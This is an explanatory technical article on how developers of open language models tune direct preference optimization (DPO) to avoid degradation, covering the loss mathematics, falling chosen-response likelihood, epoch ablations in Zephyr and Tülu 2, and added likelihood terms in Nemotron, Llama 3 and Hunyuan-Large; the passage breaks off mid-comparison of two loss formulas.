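# How open model developers keep direct preference optimization from degrading their models

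## What DPO trains and how a run can go wrong

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method fits a separate reward model to the preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it, sampling new responses during training. DPO instead minimizes a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, without the separate reward model or the sampling.

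Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, apply DPO late in training. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses, DPO follows, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often comes last. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this order for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the family's 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine, so a badly tuned DPO run can quickly damage a model that took weeks to build.

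The order of DPO and reinforcement learning varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project that put reinforcement learning before DPO and released its 70-billion-parameter model straight from the DPO stage, so no later stage could repair any damage. Some developers skip DPO altogether. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the reward applies to the model's own outputs rather than to a fixed dataset.

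Most public knowledge of these choices comes from model reports, which developers publish with a model to describe its data, training stages, settings and test scores. Some reports accompany only the final weights, while a fully open release like Olmo 3 adds the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. Even a fully open release may include a report that lists a safeguard without testing it through an ablation, a rerun with one choice changed or removed. Without an ablation, a safeguard's presence in a successful recipe is weak evidence that it had any effect.

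### The loss

A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −200.

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model from which the run starts. For a prompt x with a chosen (preferred) response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

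loss = −log σ(m)

m = β · ( log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The log-ratio is the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is positive if the response has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. β is a positive constant that the developer picks, and m is the margin. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs.

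The formula is derived from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximizes the reward r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. For the optimal model, π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the difference, leaving σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice.

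The gradient, the direction in which each update changes the model's parameters, shows how the pairs share out the work:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) )

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and the factor β·σ(−m) sets the strength of that push. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, m is strongly negative and the weight is close to β. As the model comes to rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, the weight approaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the margin wider, however wide it already is.

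Suppose β = 0.1 and both responses in a pair start at log-probability −200. The model still equals its reference, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.05. If training then moves the chosen response to −210 and the rejected one to −270, the log-ratios become −10 and −70, the margin becomes 0.1 · 60 = 6, and the loss falls to about 0.0025. The loss is now close to zero, even though the chosen response is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely than it was. The margin and the loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −190 and the rejected one had fallen to −250, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

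A 22,000-fold drop in probability, spread evenly over 200 tokens, lowers the probability of each by about 5 percent, and a reader might notice nothing. If the whole drop falls on a single token, such as the one that ends a message, the model will almost never produce that token in that place.

The same numbers show what β does. With β = 0.1, a margin of 6 shrinks the weight to about 0.00025, a two-hundredth of its starting value, and the pair hardly moves the model. With β = 0.01, the same change in the two responses' probabilities would give a margin of only 0.6, a loss of 0.44 and a weight about fourteen times larger, so the pair would continue to move the model. This is why, in theory, a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. The theory does not supply a value, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, says the best β depends on the model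 and the data.

### Why both responses can fall together

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so a DPO update meant to raise the probability of the chosen response or lower that of the rejected one also changes the probabilities of other responses. As a result, the chosen response may not become more likely, as it would if each response's probability could be adjusted separately.

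Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced the mechanism for a one-token response. The model turns the prompt into a vector and scores each candidate token by how well the token's vector aligns with it. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and a third token's vector may align with the difference better than the chosen token's does. The third token then gains probability while the chosen token loses it. Their analysis suggests that longer responses behave similarly, with the chosen response tending to lose more probability the more similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are.

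Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on one prompt at a time. When they trained a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "Yes", with a lowercase letter or a leading space. They call the OLMo result catastrophic and the Llama result benign, although the probability fell further in the Llama model.

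Single-token answers are an artificial setting, but pairs of similar responses are common in real data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this to how developers now generate preference datasets. It also shows the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses falling sharply on test examples, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, observed this process in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses became more likely at first. As the probability of the rejected responses neared zero, the chosen ones became less likely too, and probability shifted to the two unseen responses. The paper argues that as a rejected response grows rare, the loss becomes far more sensitive to its probability than to that of the chosen response. This argument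 is less decisive than it looks, because the gradient above gives the two responses equal weight in terms of log-probabilities. The toy run is better evidence, though it lasted 500 passes through the data.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what minimizes the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. Each pair has only one verdict, so the data contain no disagreement and the best-fitting reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses is infinite. Any model that gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones anything above zero then reaches the minimum of the loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on text found nowhere in the data. β can slow the approach to such a solution, but the solution remains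 a minimum for every β above zero.

Real runs stop long before that point, and a few settings determine how early. The learning rate scales the size of each update to the weights. The batch size is the number of pairs used for each update. An epoch is one pass through the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. For the stage of Apertus 70B that used a fixed dataset, Xu and colleagues chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 128 and one epoch over 245,898 pairs, or about 1,900 updates.

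### Drift, preference overfitting and degradation

Reports often call anything that goes wrong in a DPO run "overfitting", which conflates at least three different things. Drift is movement away from the reference model, whether it helps or harms. Preference overfitting is near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs without a matching gain on held-out ones. Degradation is a measured loss of quality, such as lower benchmark scores, repetition, broken endings or lost skills. Each can occur without the other two, and a safeguard against one may not help with the others.

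Some drift from the reference model is unavoidable, and it can include a modest fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, which is not in itself a sign of a problem. *From r to Q\** (2024) explains why. The log-ratio, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the trained model, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often build the reference by SFT on the chosen responses. To the extent that the reference has learned to produce such responses, their average log-ratio has to fall. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it fell when SFT came before DPO and stayed above zero when the run skipped SFT.

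Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the point at which it becomes one. They trained two Cohere models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to estimate how often the results would beat other models on 433 prompts. The best scores lay in the middle range, where the chosen responses were neither as likely as possible nor very unlikely. Runs that opened the widest gaps between chosen and rejected responses got worse, especially after 1,000 steps. With 62,600 pairs in batches of 32, that is only about half an epoch, so a rule of stopping after one epoch would have come too late. (Their learning rates were also five to ten times the one that Apertus used on its fixed dataset.)

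Shi and colleagues also tested models on two sets of factual questions, and those that kept the chosen responses more likely answered better. The same amount of drift could therefore improve open-ended writing and degrade factual recall. They did find a warning sign that requires no judge. In the DPO runs, the spread of probability among the ten most likely next tokens widened at first and later narrowed, and it often began to narrow when quality began to fall.

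A model overfits to preferences when it memorizes which response is preferred in each training pair. It can do this for thousands of pairs with little drift on any of them, because training accuracy counts a pair as correct whenever its margin is above zero, whether the margin is 6 or 0.01. This doesn't necessarily make the model's writing worse. For example, one of the first open recipes, from 2023, reportedly reached near-perfect training accuracy with no visible harm.

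A model can also degrade when there is no fixed set of pairs to memorize. For part of its training, Apertus used online DPO, which samples new responses from the current model for each batch of prompts, has a judge model score them, and trains on the best and the worst. When Xu and colleagues applied the best online settings for their 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter SFT model, the average response shrank from 280 tokens to 160. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate combined with a larger β avoided the damage. The first run may have overfitted to the judge's scoring, which is different from memorizing pairs, and a held-out set of pairs from the same judge might not have exposed the problem.

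Sometimes drift clearly causes the harm. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because probability moved away from the preferred refusals and towards answers that complied, a shift that can't be detected from a falling loss.

Some developers of open models change the DPO loss by adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that holds up the probability of the chosen response, dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response, or raising β. Others exclude from the loss the formatting tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Developers also limit the amount of training by using a lower learning rate, fewer pairs or a single epoch. After training, they can average the weights of several models into one, or test several saved checkpoints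 and release the one that scores best.

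## The first open recipes in 2023: three epochs and overfitting that did no visible harm

In October 2023, five months after Rafailov and colleagues published DPO, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released a chat model called Zephyr-7B. The team tried one, two and three epochs of DPO, and the three-epoch model got the best chat scores, even though the model already ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after one epoch. In much of machine learning, that would be a reason to stop, because more training on memorized data tends to make a model worse on new data.

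### Zephyr-7B

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT, the team used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and opened simple answers with disclaimers about having no personal experiences. The team corrected the capitalization in the data and filtered it down to about 200,000 dialogues.

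The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models, rated by GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always rejecting the worst response, to get more varied pairs whose responses were harder to tell apart.

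They used the plain DPO loss with β at 0.1 and a batch size of 32. The learning rate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly. Each epoch took about 2,000 updates, so the final model was trained for about 6,000 updates over three epochs.

GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

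| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| One epoch of SFT, one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| One epoch of SFT, three of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

The one-epoch DPO model beat the SFT model by 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the reported error of about 1.2 points. The three-epoch model scored another 4.5 points higher, so nearly all the AlpacaEval gain came from training after the model had already fitted its preference pairs. On MT-Bench, the gain from SFT to one epoch was about equal to the gain from one epoch to three.

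More exposure to good answers doesn't explain this. When Tunstall and colleagues replaced DPO with an epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses, the scores dropped to 6.19 and 78.54 percent. But their comparison can't separate the effect of repeating the data from that of making more updates. Separating the two would have required a single epoch over three times as many pairs.

They also report an exception: if the SFT stage had run for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. They offer no explanation, but the finding that three epochs of DPO did no visible harm therefore applies only to a model trained with one epoch of SFT. Skipping SFT was far worse. That model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and 30.76 percent on AlpacaEval, and after finishing an answer it would carry on with a string of the tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak.

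### How accuracy can saturate while answers improve

Training accuracy counts a pair as correct once its margin is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At a margin of 1, a pair still has more than half of its original weight in the gradient, and at a margin of 3 it has about a tenth. A model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still learn from all of them. Since every response depends on the same parameters, a habit that the pairs encourage, such as giving fuller answers, can spread to prompts outside the training set.

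The logged training accuracy jumps in the second epoch because the model has already trained on those pairs. During the first epoch every pair is new, so the logged figure is in effect accuracy on unseen pairs. The jump is good evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model has also stopped learning anything general.

According to Hugging Face's model card, Zephyr ranked 78 percent of held-out pairs correctly, far below its accuracy in training, so it is a clear case of preference overfitting. The reference model gives every pair a margin of zero, equivalent to a coin toss, and has a loss of 0.693. After three epochs of DPO, Zephyr's average loss on the held-out pairs was worse, at 0.750.

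The two figures are consistent because the model was overconfident. Its average margin on held-out pairs was 3.8, which implies 98 percent certainty about which response is better. With margins this wide, mistakes add a lot to the loss. A pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, more than four times that of a coin toss. Since the model got about one pair in five wrong, a modest number of confident errors could outweigh all its correct rankings.

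The card also records how far the model drifted. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by about 45, from roughly −254 to −299, while that of the rejected responses fell by about 83, the same pattern as in the worked example earlier. Zephyr's chat scores suggest that the lost probability went to text that GPT-4 rated at least as highly.

Shi and colleagues used the same batch size but saw quality fall after only about 1,000 updates. The most likely reason for the difference is that their learning rates were 10 to 20 times Zephyr's. The peak learning rate times the number of updates roughly indicates how far a run can move the weights. This product is 0.003 for all three of Zephyr's epochs, and between 0.005 and 0.01 for the first 1,000 updates in Shi and colleagues' runs. By this measure, Zephyr's run could move the weights less, even though it made six times as many updates.

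The reference model may also help. *THaLLE* (2024), a report on models for financial-analyst exams, reports that DPO overfits more slowly than SFT and suggests that the reference model acts as a restraint. This is weak support, since the SFT runs that overfitted had poorly tuned settings. And as Fisch and colleagues showed, the restraint doesn't remove the bad solutions to the DPO loss.

### Tülu 2: the same settings at up to 70 billion parameters

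In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried Zephyr's recipe on much larger models. They started from Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and ran SFT for two epochs on a mixture of 326,154 examples to produce the Tülu 2 models. For DPO they kept UltraFeedback and Zephyr's learning rate, β, batch size and three epochs. The largest model took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips.

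To their surprise, the settings worked at every size. They describe the 70-billion-parameter model as the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale and single out the low learning rate as necessary for stable training. The table gives the models' scores before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, % wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
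| MT-Bench (chat, 1–10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (coding) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
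| ToxiGen (% toxic output, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO greatly improves open-ended answers and leaves most other abilities about where they were. That is fair for knowledge and coding, but reasoning scores fell by 2 to 3 points at two of the three model sizes. Multilingual ability did degrade, with the largest model losing 17.8 points on TydiQA, a third of its score. That model's average across the table's benchmarks, excluding MT-Bench, fell from 73.8 to 72.1, even though the average includes AlpacaEval, which rose by 8.5 points.

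They point out that most of the SFT and DPO data was in English, and they suggest adding other languages to both stages. If they are right, the data caused the damage, and a single epoch might have caused much of it. But they didn't compare three epochs with one, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from the second and third epochs.

The Tülu 2 models had two epochs of SFT before DPO, the condition under which Tunstall and colleagues found that longer DPO harmed Zephyr. With DPO, the two larger models improved on both chat benchmarks, while the smallest improved only on AlpacaEval. There was no shorter DPO run for comparison, so any of the three might have done better still with less DPO.

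MT-Bench's eight categories show some smaller losses. Coding and mathematics scores fell at all three model sizes, by as much as 0.95 points in mathematics for the smallest model, while writing and role-play scores rose at all three. Each category has only ten questions, so any one of these changes could be noise, although declines in all six coding and mathematics comparisons seem less likely to be chance. But GSM8K and Codex-Eval, which don't use GPT-4 to grade answers, show no consistent decline.

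Averages can hide similar losses in other models. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) applied a Zephyr-style pipeline to Llama 3 8B and measured performance on eight other tasks. When the pipeline started from Meta's pretrained model, DPO raised the average by 4.6 points and only one task got worse, by 1.4 points. When it started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, the average changed by about half a point, but three tasks fell by 2.1, 3.1 and 4.8 points. Like Zephyr's exception, this hints that DPO can do more harm to a model that has already had more post-training, though the two starting models differ in many other ways.

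### Looking for the best number of epochs

Epoch ablations from 2024 give a better idea of where the benefit of more epochs ends. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses. The model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and the worst. Their loss modified DPO by dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response, altering the reference and weighting prompts differently. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if both sets were equally long.

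That win rate was 46.4 percent after one epoch, 50.9 after two, 51.7 after three and 50.6 after four. Zhao and colleagues call three epochs the sweet spot and say that more can slightly hurt. But each figure has an error of about 0.75 points, so the scores for two, three and four epochs are hard to tell apart. They suggest a plateau from the second epoch onwards more than a peak at the third. Zhao and colleagues had also tuned the other settings for three epochs, which puts the shorter runs at a disadvantage. In a separate comparison, a one-epoch run of their method reached 48.1 percent.

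Plain DPO's win rate improved more, from 38.0 percent after one epoch to 43.7 percent after three, with the settings adjusted in between. The average response also grew by 15 percent, but the win rate corrects for length, so verbosity alone is unlikely to explain the gain. This is probably the best support for Zephyr's result. However, SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, gained only 0.4 points from the same increase in epochs, and Zhao and colleagues say they can't explain the difference.

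A larger β can make performance plateau earlier. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used DPO to teach OpenHermes-7B to avoid a subject when told not to mention it. The success rate rose from 65.6 percent to 80.2 after one epoch, then only to 81.2 after two and 82.8 after three. The paper suggests that the early plateau may be due to its β of 0.5, five times Zephyr's value. This is plausible, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks sooner when β is larger. The developers favoured a single epoch because they wanted the model to remain useful for other conversations.

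Overfitting eventually damages the ranking itself when some labels are wrong and training repeats them enough. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) includes a test of plain DPO on a half-billion-parameter model, using a dataset in which a fifth of the preference labels were noisy. Between the fourth epoch and the eighth, the loss on the training labels dropped from 0.33 to 0.11, while accuracy on clean held-out pairs fell from 57.1 to 54.1 percent. The model was probably memorizing the wrong labels along with the right ones. Held-out loss rose from 0.68 to 0.73, which is still below the 0.75 on Zephyr's card. So a held-out loss above the coin-toss level doesn't by itself mean that a model's answers have become worse, and the developer has to look at the answers too.

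Three epochs had been the standard, but in late 2024 the Allen Institute for AI went back to a single epoch for Tülu 3 and used length-normalized DPO.

### What GPT-4's verdicts can miss

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and also judged Zephyr and Tülu 2 on both chat benchmarks. A model fitted to GPT-4's preferences would therefore appear to improve even if human readers saw no improvement. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

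The bias towards length matters a good deal here. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models against text-davinci-003, the baseline also used for Zephyr and Tülu 2, in which the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a model's responses. DPO made the answers of the three Tülu 2 models 15, 37 and 40 percent longer. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after DPO. Tunstall and colleagues published no lengths for their one-epoch and three-epoch models, so some of the 4.5-point gain on AlpacaEval could come from longer answers.

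Scores also shift with the judge. When Ivison and colleagues evaluated Zephyr on AlpacaEval with one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr won 86.3 percent of comparisons instead of 90.6. That difference is about as large as the gain from the two extra epochs. It doesn't cancel the gain if the same judge scored both of Zephyr's runs, but it is a reason not to compare such figures across reports.

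Unlike Tülu 2, Zephyr has no comparison of its other skills before and after DPO. Tunstall and colleagues ran four academic benchmarks on the finished model but didn't publish the SFT model's scores on them, so readers can't tell whether DPO helped or hurt. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from one of the four, TruthfulQA, so that benchmark wasn't a fair test. They also measured Zephyr at 23.7 on TydiQA and found that 64 percent of its ToxiGen completions were toxic. These results have no SFT scores to compare with either, and Tunstall and colleagues had chosen from the start not to address safety.

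These epoch ablations are also limited to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 is the only large model discussed here that was trained for three epochs, and it had the largest drop in multilingual performance. Ivison and colleagues scored it only before DPO and after the third epoch, so it is unknown when the drop began.

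## The fall in chosen likelihood and the added likelihood term, 2024

During Zephyr's DPO run, the chosen responses became less likely while the chat scores rose. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the same fall in a model almost fifty times larger, along with drops in performance. To try to prevent those drops, NVIDIA added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to DPO. This second loss equals minus the log-probability of the chosen response, so it shrinks only as that response becomes more likely. Meta and Tencent used similar terms in open models later that year. Neither NVIDIA nor Meta published a run without the term for comparison, so the evidence on whether it works comes from research papers.

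### Nemotron-4 340B

Before DPO, the Nemotron model went through two rounds of SFT, one on about 800,000 coding examples and one on 200,000 examples of many kinds. When NVIDIA then applied plain DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became steadily less likely as the gap between them widened, even where the chosen responses were good. In long runs, the model overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA gives the example of MT-Bench scores rising while MMLU scores fell, but it gives no figures for those runs.

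NVIDIA hoped the NLL term would keep the model from moving far from the preference data. It saw a particular risk of this because the responses came from several intermediate versions of the model rather than from the reference model.

An NLL term also teaches the model to imitate the chosen response, which is harmful if that response is only the better of two bad ones. NVIDIA therefore selected pairs whose chosen response was good in itself. It judged responses against the correct answer where a prompt had one, and by its own reward model's scores otherwise. It trained the model on the resulting 160,000 pairs for one epoch in batches of 256, or 625 updates. It searched for the best learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, β between 0.0003 and 0.003, and NLL weight between 0.00001 and 0.001, but didn't publish the values it chose.

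The table gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and after three rounds of a further method, reward-aware preference optimization. (The MT-Bench scores aren't comparable with Zephyr's, because NVIDIA corrected errors in the benchmark's reference answers and used a different judge.)

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reward-aware, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, 1–10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
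| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO hardly changed the scores. MT-Bench fell by 0.09 and MMLU rose by 0.1, so the trade-off that NVIDIA had seen in its plain DPO runs didn't appear here. The NLL term may not be the reason, because the training was so light that the scores might have held steady without it. The learning rate times the number of updates comes to at most 0.0002, about a sixteenth of the figure for Zephyr's three epochs.

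### Giving the margin a target

Almost all of the improvement after SFT came from the reward-aware stage. DPO uses only which response in each pair was preferred, although NVIDIA's reward model had scored both. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and others were far worse. DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses in every pair without limit, so the model unlearns good responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones.

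Reward-aware preference optimization replaces the endless push with a target. (NVIDIA shortens the name to RPO, which other papers use for different methods.) If g is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and m is the margin as before, the loss is

loss = σ(g) · log( σ(g) / σ(m) ) + (1 − σ(g)) · log( (1 − σ(g)) / (1 − σ(m)) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions of which response wins the comparison, one from the reward scores and one from the model in training. It is zero when m equals g and positive everywhere else. Its slope with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − σ(g), which is negative when m is below g and positive when m is above it, whereas the slope of the DPO loss, σ(m) − 1, is negative at every margin.

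If a pair's scores differ by 1, σ(g) is 0.73. At the start, when m is 0, the slope is −0.23, less than half as steep as DPO's −0.5. The slope reaches zero at a margin of 1. If training on other pairs has raised the margin to 3, the slope is +0.22, and training on this pair reduces the margin, partly by making the rejected response more likely. DPO is the limiting case in which every g is infinite. Fisch and colleagues, who showed that DPO has minima on text outside the data, proposed a closely related fix, which NVIDIA lists among the methods related to its own.

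Even with a target for the margin, both responses can become less likely together, which may be why NVIDIA kept the NLL term in this stage, at a weight of 0.00001.

The first round started from the DPO model and used it as the reference, and each later round did the same with the model from the round before. NVIDIA describes the improvement as uniform, which is correct compared with the DPO model, but HumanEval fell by 2.4 points in the second round and MT-Bench by 0.09 in the third. Differences in the data could also have caused some or all of the 16.5-point jump on IFEval. This stage used 300,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the DPO stage, with a looser filter on the chosen responses, and NVIDIA didn't run plain DPO on the same pairs.

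### Where the term came from

Arka Pal and colleagues had already reported the falling likelihood of chosen responses in *Smaug* in February 2024, along with an altered loss, DPO-Positive, meant to correct it. Rafailov and his co-authors cite them for the observation in *From r to Q*. Besides explaining the fall, they warn that when DPO starts from a model already trained on the chosen responses, it moves probability from all the data to responses the model extrapolates, which could cause overfitting.

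Pang, Yuan and colleagues published the best-known test of an NLL term in April 2024, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They wanted to use DPO to improve reasoning, where it had so far achieved little. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained the model on the same pairs with and without the term, and did the same with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

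| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the term to plain DPO raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. In the fourth row, DPO clearly degraded the model. SFT on correct solutions raised the MATH score to 16.8, but DPO on pairs containing those same solutions then lowered it to 10.5, below the model's score before SFT.

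Some of the benefit may come from imitating correct solutions. On MATH, SFT alone got within a point of the combined loss, so the DPO part contributed little there. On GSM8K, the combination beat SFT by 7.9 points and DPO by more, which imitation can't explain. Pang and colleagues noticed that SFT on the chosen solutions raised the likelihood of the rejected ones almost as much, presumably because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share most of their text. The DPO part of the loss lowers the likelihood of the rejected solutions again.

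On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen responses less likely during training, especially when it followed SFT, and adding the NLL term reversed the fall. On MATH, plain DPO made the chosen responses very slightly more likely, but the model still learned nothing. So a fall in chosen likelihood can't be the whole reason plain DPO did badly, and the NLL term must do more than prevent that fall.

This result, the strongest ablation in favour of the term, is hard to carry over to Nemotron because NVIDIA used the term in a different situation. In the ablation, Llama-2-70B-Chat had written nearly all of the responses itself, so both responses in each pair were fairly likely from the start. Pang and colleagues write that it's unclear whether the term is needed when the responses come from elsewhere, and that they don't know how their method would do on open-ended instructions with no single best answer.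 NVIDIA trained on responses from other models, many of them to open-ended prompts, and gave the origin of the responses as a reason for adding the term.

### Llama 3 and Hunyuan-Large

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes Meta's version. Meta gave the NLL term a weight of 0.2, citing Pang and colleagues for the method. The term was meant to maintain the desired formatting and to keep the chosen responses from losing log-probability, a problem for which Meta cited both Pang and colleagues and Pal and colleagues.

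The second purpose is new and relates to another of Meta's safeguards, which left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. Meta doesn't say whether the NLL term still covered those tokens. If it did, it was the only part of the loss that trained the model to end its messages properly.

Tencent followed in November with *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), which describes a model that uses 52 billion of its parameters per token. Tencent cites the Nemotron and Llama 3 reports for its term and gives the same reason, to stop the chosen responses from losing log-probability, but doesn't give the term's weight. Its DPO stage combined a fixed dataset with online training, and it used an exponential moving average (presumably of the model's weights) to limit reward hacking and the loss of other skills. The report is good evidence that the idea had spread, but we can learn little from it about what the term contributes.

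### Why the weight means little by itself

NVIDIA's largest weight is 0.001, Meta's is 0.2 and Pang and colleagues' is 1. It would be natural to conclude that NVIDIA applied the term very lightly. But developers can define the NLL term in two ways, and the difference between them is larger than the difference between most of these weights. With α as the weight, the combined loss is either

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y_c|x)

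or

loss = −log σ(m) − (α / |y_c|) · log π(y_c|x)

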